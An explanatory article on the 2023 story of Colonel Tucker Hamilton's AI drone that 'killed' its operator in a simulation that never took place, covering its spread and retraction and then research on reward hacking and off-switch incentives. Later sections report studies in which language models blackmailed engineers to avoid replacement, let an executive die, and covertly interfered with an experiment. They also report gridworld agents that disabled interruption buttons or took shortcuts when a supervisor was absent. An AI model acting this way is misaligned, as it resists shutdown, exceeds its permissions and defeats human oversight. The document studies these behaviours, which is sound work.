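# Tucker Hamilton and the 2023 story of an AI drone that killed its operator

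## Hamilton's work and what he told the London summit in May 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's Chief of AI Test and Operations, told a London conference that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulation because the operator kept it from scoring points. No such simulation had taken place, and by 2 June Hamilton had withdrawn the account as a hypothetical "thought experiment", according to the fact-checking charity Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone...* (2023). People still discuss the story because he continued to call the outcome plausible, and because it is a simple, memorable example of a real problem in AI research, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers never wanted.

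### From test pilot to AI test chief

Hamilton was a pilot long before he worked on AI. According to *Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton*, a speaker's biography from the military conference organiser IDGA, he took an aerospace engineering degree at the University of Colorado, flew the F-15C fighter, and then served in Germany as an air liaison officer and in Afghanistan, where he helped set up a surveillance squadron. After the Air Force's test pilot school, he was project pilot for eleven programmes at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, several of them for new missiles and bombs. He then managed developmental test flying of the F-35 for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps, and later commanded the F-35 test force at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

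Developmental testing takes place before an aircraft or weapon enters ordinary service. Engineers state what it should do, crews try it under controlled conditions, and the test team records where it falls short. A good tester spends much of the day imagining what might go wrong, which is relevant to the drone story.

After working on the F-35, Hamilton moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to direct the AI Accelerator, which the Department of the Air Force runs with the university. Work there began in January 2020 on ten research projects. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021), the department and MIT chose the projects jointly, whereas the department would normally advertise topics and award grants. In January 2022, the magazine reported that 16 members of the Air Force and Space Force were working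 with about 140 MIT researchers, including on non-combat subjects such as scheduling training and sorting data.

Later in 2022 he returned to Eglin to command the 96th Operations Group. The group tests conventional munitions on aircraft from the A-10 to the F-15EX, and its work ranges from laboratory and ground trials to open-air flights. He was also AI test chief, and still held both posts when the Air Force's magazine interviewed him for Eddins's *At Altitude*, some months after the London talk. He has since left the service and runs STEM-ED, a non-profit with a robotics competition for young people, according to his publisher's page, BenBella Books' *Tucker Hamilton*.

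Two projects illustrate what testing autonomous aircraft involves. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which Hamilton helped develop for the F-16. It projects the aircraft's path against a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, perhaps after losing consciousness or misjudging the ground, the system takes the controls and pulls the aircraft up. The Air Force introduced it in 2014. Pilots had resisted it because it flew the aircraft for them.

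Hamilton made this his standard answer to people who doubted AI. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the military had waited 14 years before requiring such technology, and that at least 17 F-16 pilots died in that time in collisions it could have prevented. The technology worked, he said, but "people didn't trust it". Hamilton became famous for a story about a machine overriding a human, but he had spent years arguing for one that overrides pilots to save their lives.

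The comparison is limited, though, because Auto-GCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, and a tester can check the aircraft's behaviour against them. Much of today's AI learns its behaviour from training, and nobody has written out what it will do in each case. Hamilton has since taken care to explain the difference between autonomy and AI, for instance to the podcaster Davies in *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots*.

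Project VENOM, short for Viper Experimentation and Next-Gen Operations Mode, is part of this newer work. It gives the Air Force six F-16s that can fly and carry out other tasks autonomously, so that testers at Eglin can refine the software and the tactics for using it. The defence news site The War Zone reports in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* (2023) that Hamilton was directly involved. Eglin also worked with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a stealthy uncrewed aircraft. The Valkyrie first flew under AI control on 25 July 2023, two months after the London talk, according to the notes to Wings Over the Rockies' *Behind the Wings*, a museum podcast on which Hamilton was a guest. By May 2023 the Air Force was serious about having AI fly aircraft, but it was still at the stage of first flights.

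### What he thought before the talk

In 2022, a year before the summit, Hamilton spoke to the trade publication Defence IQ. *Interview with Director of the Department of the Airforce-Artificial Intelligence* presents him as head of the department's only dedicated AI unit. He had no doubt that armed forces needed the technology: "AI is not a nice to have, AI is not a fad," he said, in a line that The Guardian later quoted. He called AI a tool that nations must wield, but warned that "if addressed improperly, it will be our downfall".

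Hamilton called AI "very brittle", meaning that an opponent could easily trick or manipulate it. A program that has learned to recognise something from examples may fail when somebody alters the input slightly, even if a person would notice nothing odd. The War Zone also quotes him as saying that developers needed "more awareness on why the software code is making certain decisions". Together, these faults make a system hard to test, because if nobody can explain why it chose one target over another, even a hundred correct choices in a trial give only limited assurance about the next.

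Hamilton complained to Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Defense Department needed money for the infrastructure to share data securely and run machine learning on it. He said the pace of algorithm development did not worry him.

### The summit

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body for aerospace, held its Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. The advance notice, which the French-based Air and Space Academy posted as *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit* (2023), discussed preparing British and allied forces to fight together against many threats at once. Just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates from air forces, industry, universities and the press attended.

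Afterwards the society published a long account of the summit by its editor in chief and his deputy, Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Nearly all later coverage of Hamilton's talk relies on this text. It condenses two days with parallel sessions, and Robinson and Bridgewater warn that it can offer only a snapshot. Most of it covers the war in Ukraine, the next generation of fighters, cheap drones and procurement. A few paragraphs near the end cover Hamilton's talk, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. One picture is captioned with the question of whether an AI-enabled combat drone could turn on its creators.

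Robinson and Bridgewater report two warnings from Hamilton before they describe the drone. He cautioned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to deceive, a point he had made in 2022. He also said that AI produces highly unexpected strategies for reaching its goal, and gave the drone as an example. This second problem can arise without an enemy trying to deceive the AI, if someone has specified its goal badly.

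### Points, rewards and training

Following the example requires a rough understanding of reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. Instead of showing the system the right answer, the designers let it act, usually in a computer simulation, and give it a number called the reward, which works like points in a game. The training procedure then adjusts the system so that actions that led to more points become more likely. After many rounds, the system has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that tends to earn a high total.

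The designers specify what they want only through the points. If they reward the destruction of missile sites but leave out something else they care about, the training procedure cannot take it into account. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns points in a way the designers did not intend.

### The operator story, step by step

In the story, the drone's mission is suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD). It must find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites. Air Marshal Johnny Stringer of NATO Air Command had opened the summit by stressing the importance of SEAD in light of the war in Ukraine. A human operator makes the final "go" or "no-go" decision on each of the drone's strikes.

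Robinson and Bridgewater introduce this in their own words as something that happened in "one simulated test". They write that training had "reinforced" destroying the SAM as the preferred option, and that the AI then decided the operator's refusals were interfering with its "higher mission" and attacked the operator.

Hamilton is then quoted describing the same events: "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." The operator would approve a strike, he said. At times, however, the operator told the drone not to attack a threat it had identified, "but it got its points by killing that threat". He said the drone therefore killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective".

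The trainers then try to fix this by teaching the system that killing the operator is bad: "You're gonna lose points if you do that." The drone stops killing the operator and instead destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to send the order to hold fire. Hamilton is not quoted on whether anyone tried another fix.

Hamilton gave no figures, but invented ones help explain the logic. Suppose there are ten SAM sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes.

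| What the drone does | Points before the repair | Points after a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Before the trainers add a penalty for killing the operator, obeying scores lower than either killing the operator or destroying the communication tower. The penalty removes the gain from killing the operator but not from destroying the tower, which also stops the operator's orders from reaching the drone. This reasoning assumes that the drone is free to fire when it receives no orders, which the story never states. It also shows only which action scores best, not whether a real training run would ever find it.

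Hamilton said the system "started realising" that the operator stood in its way, and reporters described it as making decisions. A system of this kind could learn to attack its operator without realising anything. It would be enough that, in some rounds of training, an attack on the operator happened to come before a higher score, and that the training procedure then made such attacks more frequent. The wording makes the story easier to follow, but it also makes the drone sound more like a disobedient subordinate than a program trained with a flawed scoring rule.

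Hamilton drew a lesson about ethics from the story, telling the audience that you can't have a conversation about AI, machine learning or autonomy "if you're not going to talk about ethics and AI". AI ethics has a fairly definite meaning in the US military. The notes to the Wings Over the Rockies podcast list the Defense Department's five principles for AI as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can disengage a system when it behaves in ways they did not intend. The drone in the story attacks this ability, first by killing the operator who can forbid a strike and then by cutting the link that would carry the order. The story can be read as a tester's point about control, consistent with what Hamilton had been saying since his time at MIT.

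### Whose words, and what "simulation" means

The phrases "simulated test" and "higher mission" are the reporters' words, not Hamilton's, as is the statement that the AI "decided" to treat refusals as interference. But Hamilton himself is quoted as saying "We were training it in simulation" and "We trained the system", both in the first person and the past tense, so one cannot conclude from the quotations that two journalists turned an illustration into an event. The quotations do lack details one would expect from a tester describing a test, including the date, the name of the software, and how many runs it took before the drone attacked the operator.

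A simulation, in the usual technical sense, is a computer model that calculates what follows from a system's actions. Jason Jones of the games company Matrix Games described a real one at the same summit. Gamebreaker, a project of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, pairs AI with the professional version of a commercial wargame and plays it repeatedly to find the mix of forces that wins most efficiently. Robinson and Bridgewater report his figure of "200 quadrillion game states" explored. A program like this can surprise its builders, which teaches them something about the program, or at least about the model they put it in.

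A thought experiment involves no software. Somebody imagines a case and reasons about what would happen, so the result can be no better than the reasoning, and it cannot be evidence that a machine did something. Thought experiments can still be useful, and armed forces often use invented cases. Right after covering Hamilton's talk, the society's report describes the work of Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, a US exchange officer with the Royal Air Force, who was writing fictional scenarios to make decision-makers think about drones and AI. Military speakers sometimes use the word "simulation" even when officers merely talk a scenario through. Hamilton may have had that looser sense in mind, though it fits poorly with an account of points, penalties and retraining.

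## How the report spread and was withdrawn, 1–5 June 2023

Robinson and Bridgewater published their highlights on 26 May 2023, two days after the summit closed. The passage about Hamilton attracted little attention until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it on social media, according to *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* on the military news site Sandboxx. Many of these people left out, or had missed, that the killing was supposed to have happened in a simulation.

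One tweet that Full Fact examined had been shared hundreds of times. It retold the story in five short lines without the word "simulation", which appears only in the attached screenshot. Full Fact does not say who wrote the tweet. *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), on the website of the radio station 98.7 The River, credits a Twitter user called Armand Domalewski, who had taken the story from the society's report. The station also garbled the story, writing that the human operator had already given the drone "the final go-ahead".

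### The stories of 1 June

News organisations picked the story up on Thursday 1 June. The best known version was *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, published by Vice in its technology section, Motherboard. Channel 4, which fact-checked the story the next day, said it drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. Insider reported that a drone had "tried to attack its human operator in a US military simulation". Fox News described a simulation that "kills operator before being told it is bad" and then destroys a "control tower", though Hamilton had said it was a communication tower. The Guardian (2023) called it "a virtual test staged by the US military".

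All of these rest on the same few paragraphs by Robinson and Bridgewater, and some of the copying was careless. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote, outside any quotation marks, that AI "creates highly unexpected strategies to achieve its goal", but Vice and The Guardian both printed most of that sentence as a quotation from Hamilton. The defence news site Defense One went further in *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'*, attributing to him the reporters' whole sentence about the AI deciding that refusals interfered with its "higher mission" and stating that he had seen the test himself. He may have said something close to this on stage, but the society's report does not quote him as saying it. These attributions gave a colonel's authority to the parts of the story that sound most like a machine forming a plan.

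Vice asked for comment from the 96th Test Wing, the Eglin unit that includes Hamilton's group, and from the AI Accelerator at MIT. The Guardian asked the society and the Air Force. Both outlets published before anyone replied.

### The denial and the rewritten headlines

The Air Force gave the first official answer to Insider journalists Charles R. Davis and Paul Squire, who had asked it to confirm the story. Its spokesperson Ann Stefanek told them that no such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then contacted the society, which on 2 June added his correction to its report.

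Vice recorded the time of each change to its article but not the time zone. At 8.37 pm on 1 June it put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no one had actually died. It added the Air Force's denial at 12.55 am on 2 June and Hamilton's admission that he "misspoke" at 7.30 am. The changes took just under eleven hours, mostly overnight in the United States.

By then the coverage had shifted from the drone to the officer's mistake. In *AI #15*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2023) gives the final headline as "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test". Insider had first reported that a drone tried to attack its operator, but OODA Loop's digest of the revised article is titled *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning*. Fox News rewrote its opening to say that the Air Force was "pushing back".

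Other outlets changed their stories less. The War Zone put "Thought Experiment" in its headline and an update near the top, but kept an opening sentence in which an officer says that a drone attacked its controllers in a simulated test. The motoring site Jalopnik kept the text of *AI Drone Decided Human Operator Was The Real Threat To Its Mission* (2023), added a note ending "We regret the error", and ran a separate correction, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. The least accurate headline is probably TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, which presents an imaginary operator's death as a real official's, although the article does mention a simulation.

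The denial also spread second-hand. Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that 'killed' operator* (2023) cites The Guardian, which cited Insider. On 3 June The Guardian ran a follow-up headlined "US colonel retracts comments on simulated drone attack 'thought experiment'". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks companies' conduct, filed that article as *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023), although the operator story does not involve generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

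Sandboxx complains that readers mostly ignored the correction. That may be right, but it gives no figures, and nobody seems to have measured how many people saw the original story but not the correction. The claim did keep circulating afterwards. A note kept by Birdwatch Archive (2023) shows that late on 2 June, Twitter users were still attaching a warning to a post that repeated it. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, granted that a number of retractions came out very quickly, but thought "the damage was done".

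### The official statements side by side

| Who, and when | On whether it happened | On what went wrong | On whether it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stefanek to Insider, by the early hours of 2 June | The Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" | The remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal" | Nothing |
| Stefanek to Vice, Full Fact and others, from 2 June | The same, and "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" | The same | Nothing |
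| Hamilton, through the society, 2 June | "We've never run that experiment"; no weaponised AI tested in this way, "real or simulated" | He "mis-spoke" about a thought experiment "from outside the military" | "A plausible outcome" |
| An Air Force spokesperson to DefenseScoop, by 14 June | Nothing new | "Inaccurate reporting" | Nothing |

The statements agree that the Air Force ran no such simulation, but they disagree about who or what caused the confusion. Stefanek blamed missing context, Hamilton blamed himself, and by the middle of the month the Air Force was blaming the press. The last explanation is hard to accept. Some outlets embellished the story, but most quoted Hamilton's key sentences as the society had printed them, so they repeated his mistake rather than misquoting him. "Anecdotal" is also an odd word for an invented case, since an anecdote is usually about something that happened.

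Stefanek used the phrase "thought experiment" in her later statements, but not in her reply to Insider as first reported. Hamilton also used it in his correction. The published versions do not show which of them used it first.

Hamilton withdrew the claims that the Air Force had trained such a drone and that any simulation had taken place, but he did not withdraw his reasoning. His main point was that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome". He added that the example "illustrates the real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability". The society's note uses stronger wording, describing the scenario as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes". The note does not put "likely" in quotation marks, so it may be the society's word. Whether the outcome is plausible without a simulation as evidence is a technical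 question, and neither Hamilton nor Stefanek gave a technical argument that it is.

### Does the correction fit the quoted words?

"Mis-spoke" does not easily fit Hamilton's quoted words. It suggests a slip, such as saying "test" for "scenario", but his account, from "We were training it in simulation" onwards, describes training, an attack and retraining. Mowshowitz wrote that Hamilton should not have said over and over that he was training a system and running simulations if he did not want people to think so. Mowshowitz found it very hard to see this as misspeaking rather than lying, though he conceded that a lie would have made little strategic sense.

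A more charitable reading is that Hamilton was using "simulation" in its looser military sense. Shanahan first guessed that he meant a BOGGSAT, officers' slang for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table". People who retell such an exercise often describe imagined events in the past tense and the first person, which would explain "we trained the system". But this reading is hard to reconcile with Hamilton's own statement that the scenario came from outside the military, because then he would not have been part of the group at the table.

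The claim that the remarks were "taken out of context" is harder still to assess, because nobody appears to have published a recording or transcript of the talk. Vice mentions a podcast as well as the written report, but in the podcast Robinson and Bridgewater discuss their highlights of the summit, and Hamilton does not speak. If Hamilton indicated during the talk that the story was hypothetical, the reporters missed it. They certainly took him to be describing a test. According to Vice, the society still maintained before Hamilton's correction that he had described a "simulated test" rather than a live one. No delegate who heard him seems to have publicly given a different account of what he said.

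Hamilton most likely told an invented story as though it had happened, for effect or out of habit. His choice of words suggests he was not a careful speaker. It is weak evidence for a secret simulation, because nobody has produced any other trace of one, such as a colleague who worked on it or a paper describing it.

### What nobody could verify

When only Stefanek's denial was available, The War Zone questioned how reliable it was. The site said the public affairs office at Air Force headquarters might know little about "a relatively obscure test at Eglin", which engineers could have run entirely on computers. It had asked the 96th Test Wing but had received no reply. The doubt was reasonable then, but Hamilton's own statement largely resolves it, since his two positions made him about as well placed as anyone to know. However, he was a serving officer correcting himself in public, so someone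 who distrusts the Air Force as a whole will not consider his word independent.

Fact-checkers also could not verify every simulation the US military had run. Channel 4 reported on 2 June that it had no access to internal documents and no third-party check on every simulation. It found no evidence for this one and "strong evidence" against it, meaning Hamilton's new statement and the denial. Full Fact wrote the same day that it was "not able to verify exactly what simulations the US Air Force" or its partner organisations had run, but it found no evidence that the incident had occurred as described. It added a comment from Stefanek on 5 June.

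The same day, Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, rated the story "False" for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. She was checking an Instagram video, posted on 2 June, in which a man identified in the post as the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told the story as fact. Her verdict sounds firmer than Full Fact's but is based on the same two statements. Stefanek did not reply to her.

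The BBC spent the morning of 2 June telephoning experts in defence and AI. All those it reached were "very sceptical", according to its article *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, and one thought the original story lacked "important context". People on social media suggested that any such experiment was more likely to have followed a planned scenario than to have involved a drone that had learned its behaviour. Many doubters, including Mowshowitz, assumed that somebody had rigged or misdescribed a real simulation, and few guessed that there had been none.

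Nobody has publicly established who devised the scenario. Hamilton said it came from "outside the military" but gave no name. Full Fact had no further details, and The War Zone was still asking for them when it last updated its article. Later retellings made the origin sound more definite than it is. For example, the warning on Twitter attributed the thought experiment to "an outside organization", which Hamilton had not done.

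Mowshowitz reproduces a remark by Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, which the economist Tyler Cowen had passed on, that this was "an entire, prepared story as opposed to an actual simulation" and that nobody had trained any models. Harris turned out to be right, but he does not say in the remark who wrote the story, so it is not a reason to credit him with it.

Shanahan hoped the Air Force would let Hamilton clear this up by meeting with twenty defence reporters. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton, the spokesperson replied with the sentence about inaccurate reporting and a promise to keep looking for opportunities to share information.

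### Why it travelled so far

The story spread more easily because it had only one written source. Any outlet could reproduce it in a few minutes, and readers who looked for confirmation would find a dozen other articles, all taken from the same page. A respectable professional society had published that page, and its heading already made the *Terminator* comparison. Hamilton's job title also helped, because a warning about an AI test from the Chief of AI Test and Operations looked like a report from the person responsible. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman admits in Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* that he would have handled the story as Insider and Motherboard did.

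The timing also mattered, because the story followed two public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", with Elon Musk among the signatories. On 30 May the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The screenshots of Hamilton's story began to circulate the next day. DroneDJ's *When bloodthirsty AI drone 'killed' its human operator during tests* (2023) opens with the laboratories' warning and then turns directly to the drone, and Defense One ended its report of the denial with the same warning.

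The two came a day apart, which does not prove that one caused the other. A story this vivid might have spread in any month, but the society's report had been online since 26 May without attracting much attention. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and is now at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that a year earlier the story might have interested "a few niche communities who look at military AI".

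## Would a drone trained this way attack its operator?

Hamilton said nobody had to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. His claim holds for a drone trained under one particular set of rules, but not under others that sound almost the same.

### What the scoring rewards

In the same invented mission as before, ten SAM sites are worth 10 points each and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The answer depends largely on whether the drone may fire when the operator is silent. A veto rule lets it fire unless the operator says no, while an approval rule lets it fire only after the operator says yes.

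| Rules (illustration only) | Obeys | Kills the operator first | Cuts the link first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, no penalty | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Veto rule, 20 points off for killing the operator | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Veto rule, 40 points off for killing the operator | 70 | 60 | 100 |
| Approval rule, no penalty | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto rule, but only strikes with an explicit yes earn points | 70 | 0 | 0 |

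Under the veto rule, an attack gains the drone the points it would otherwise lose to refusals. Three refusals would lose it 30 points, so a penalty for killing the operator deters the drone only if it exceeds 30. Six refusals would lose it 60 points, and even a 50-point penalty would then be too small. The trainers would have to set the penalty without knowing how cautious the operator would be, and the most cautious operator would be in the most danger. Whatever the penalty for killing the operator, the drone would still score 100 points by cutting the link.

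The table doesn't account for the missile used to attack the operator. If the drone carries ten missiles and fires one at the operator, it can destroy only nine sites, for 90 points. That is still more than the 70 points for obeying, but if the operator had forbidden only one strike, obeying would also have earned 90.

Under the approval rule, a drone that killed its operator first would earn nothing, because no approvals would follow. If it waited for all seven approvals and then attacked, it would still have 70 points. The same holds if the scoring program counts only strikes that the operator has explicitly approved, because destroying the forbidden sites would then add no points. In both cases an attack can at best tie with obeying, and even a small penalty would break the tie. The drone could still gain by obtaining more approvals, for instance by making a doubtful target look certain,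 but it would need a living operator to approve the strikes.

The published account is ambiguous about whether the drone needed approval to fire. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", which suggests that it did, and in that case attacking the operator makes no sense. But Hamilton said the operator used the tower to stop the drone from killing the target, which implies that the drone would otherwise fire.

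### What else has to be true

The operator's "no" would also have to physically stop the drone from firing. If it were only a message, a drone trained purely on kills could ignore it, fire at all ten sites and collect 100 points without attacking the operator. Yet the drone would still have to be able to fire at the operator, who would be unlikely to permit that strike. Someone would therefore have had to build a system that blocked only strikes on SAM sites, or one that let the drone fire before the operator had time to object.

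The War Zone raised a similar problem before Hamilton's correction. It asked whether the software could rewrite its own parameters during the mission if it needed human input before any lethal strike. It also asked why the designers had only deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of ruling them out, for example by geofencing, which keeps a system from operating in a mapped area. Its last question was about fail-safes, since an isolated kill switch or a way to shut off the weapons, engine or sensors might have been enough.

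These questions matter because the drone cannot make up for breaking a hard limit by scoring more points elsewhere, as it could with a penalty. But a hard limit protects only what the designers thought to include. A geofence around the operator's cabin would not protect a tower several miles away. A more general safeguard would be for the drone to hold fire whenever it loses contact, which is another form of the approval rule.

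The simulation must also contain the operator and the tower as things a missile can hit. A SEAD simulator needs radars, missiles and terrain, but the operator could be a few lines of code that return "yes" or "no", with no location on the map. To get Hamilton's result, a programmer has to give the operator coordinates, let weapons kill the operator, and make the refusals stop when the operator dies. The programmer has to do the same for the tower. A tester looking for this problem might well do all that, but it is unlikely to happen by accident.

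Finally, the drone would have to discover the attack during training. A reinforcement learner acts more or less at random early on, so it would have to hit the operator by chance and then attack sites it would otherwise have had to leave alone. A system that could plan ahead using a model of how its orders reach it might discover the attack without such luck. Riedl (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, called it "theoretically possible" for a system to learn to disable its kill switch if it had enough sensors and means of acting, and kept learning while in use. A drone whose training had ended before deployment could only carry over behavior it had learned in the simulator.

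### Systems that take their scoring literally

These conditions are demanding, but the basic mechanism is common. Scharre told DefenseScoop that reinforcement learners often do surprising things, but rarely because they have "some higher-level understanding" and turn on a controller. More often, they are "taking the directions literally or finding hacks in their reward system". He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game before the last brick fell so that it never lost. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) cites a 2013 Tetris program that used the same trick.

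Scharre was explaining why he had doubted the story, but his point does not rule the story out, because killing the operator would itself be a way to hack the reward system.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "a practical daily issue" and gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery.

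The more likely failures of AI weapons may be less dramatic than the one Hamilton described. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical system whose task is to reduce the enemy's presence, as measured by the sound of gunfire. It begins attacking other sources of loud noise, including construction sites and fireworks. A badly chosen measure is enough to cause this failure and harm civilians, even without a simulated operator or a gap in the firing controls.

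### Research on interruption before 2023

Researchers had been studying for years how human interruptions affect what a robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a robot that gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward from working outdoors, which gives the robot an unintended incentive to stay inside. A robot that could disable its off switch might learn to do that instead.

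Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's own action, and to use a learning method that such overrides do not distort. One method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available afterwards, whether or not the robot goes on to take it, so being stopped does not lower the estimate. Another, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually follows, so interruptions do lower the estimate, though a simple modification removes the effect. What a drone learns therefore depends on its learning method as well as its scoring. In theory, if the operator's refusals worked as overrides, a Q-learning drone would have no reason to kill the operator, even under the veto rule.

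*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports what is probably the closest real test of the operator story. A program had to cross a small grid, representing a warehouse, to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it lost one point per step. On the way it had to enter a square that, half the time, held it there until the round ended. A button elsewhere on the grid disabled this interruption, but reaching it required a detour.

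Two learning algorithms each completed 20 training runs of a million steps, with a random starting point for each run. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which is related to Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as the theory predicted, after a small adjustment made it learn from the action the override imposed instead of the one it had selected.

Another of their grids resembles the second half of Hamilton's story. The program lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. The penalty changed their behaviour only where it applied, just as a penalty for killing the operator would not protect the tower.

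This supports Hamilton better than anything he offered himself. An ordinary learning algorithm disabled a control on its behaviour when its only incentive was points. However, the grids measured at most ten squares by ten, and the experimenters had deliberately put the button where the program could reach it. Even so, Leike and colleagues found that random moves were an inefficient way to explore, and they had to tune the algorithms a good deal before the algorithms maximised even the visible reward.

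Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead asked, in *The Off-Switch Game*, what a robot would have to believe to leave its off switch alone. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to decide whether to stop it. Let U be the action's value to the human. Acting at once yields the average of U, and switching off yields zero. If the human always decides correctly, waiting yields U when U is positive and zero otherwise, and the average of these outcomes is never worse than the payoff from either alternative.

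Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being a mistake worth −20. Firing at once is worth 1 on average (7 minus 6). Waiting for a sound human decision is worth 7, because the human prevents the mistakes. A robot that is unsure what its operator wants therefore benefits from the switch. A robot that is certain the strike is worth 10 learns nothing from a "no", and it has a reason to bypass the human unless it expects the human to make no mistakes. The drone in Hamilton's story is certain in this sense, because its score fixes the value of every SAM site in advance and a refusal only loses it points.

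The result is weaker if people judge badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the child switch it off. An operator under fire has better judgement than a toddler, but a system that rated its operators' judgement poorly could still have a reason to override them.

### Evidence from language models since 2025

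Most of the recent experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a study, led by Aengus Lynch, of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the study's best-known test. A model has access to a fictional company's emails, which show that an engineer is about to replace the model and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

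Another scenario closely resembles the operator story. According to LawAI, the model monitored the company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it judged unimportant. An executive was trapped in a server room with the oxygen running out, and the automatic call for help had to go through the model. Nolan reports that most of the models would take actions that led to the executive's death when they both faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans.

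Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived". The main objection, which also applies to the blackmail test, is that the researchers forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real work usually offers other options, such as asking somebody. A rate of 96% describes what a model did once the experimenters had removed those options, not how often such a situation would arise.

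Anthropic later investigated the cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat rather than tasks in which the model acts on its own. They believe that the model, faced with an unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go, most likely because of the science fiction in its training data. If they are right, stories about AI turning on its operators are part of the reason models sometimes do so in tests.

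Training a model on examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but adding good reasons for declining to the examples reduced it to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. As with the penalty for killing the operator in Hamilton's story, fixing the known failure did not fix the broader problem. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user about an ethical dilemma carried over better to different situations.

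The original scenarios may now be too well known to reveal much. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful actions in 48 runs of the blackmail test and a corporate espionage test on four newer models. It suggests that developers' training now covers these published cases, and that a real test would need harder, less public ones.

For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched specifically for new failures, and they warn against ranking models by the results. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and then interfered with it without permission in 19 of 20 runs, covertly in 11 of them. They also mention an incident outside the laboratory, in which a volunteer maintaining a piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution and the agent published an attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody died, but as in Hamilton's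 story, the system acted against a person who had told it no.

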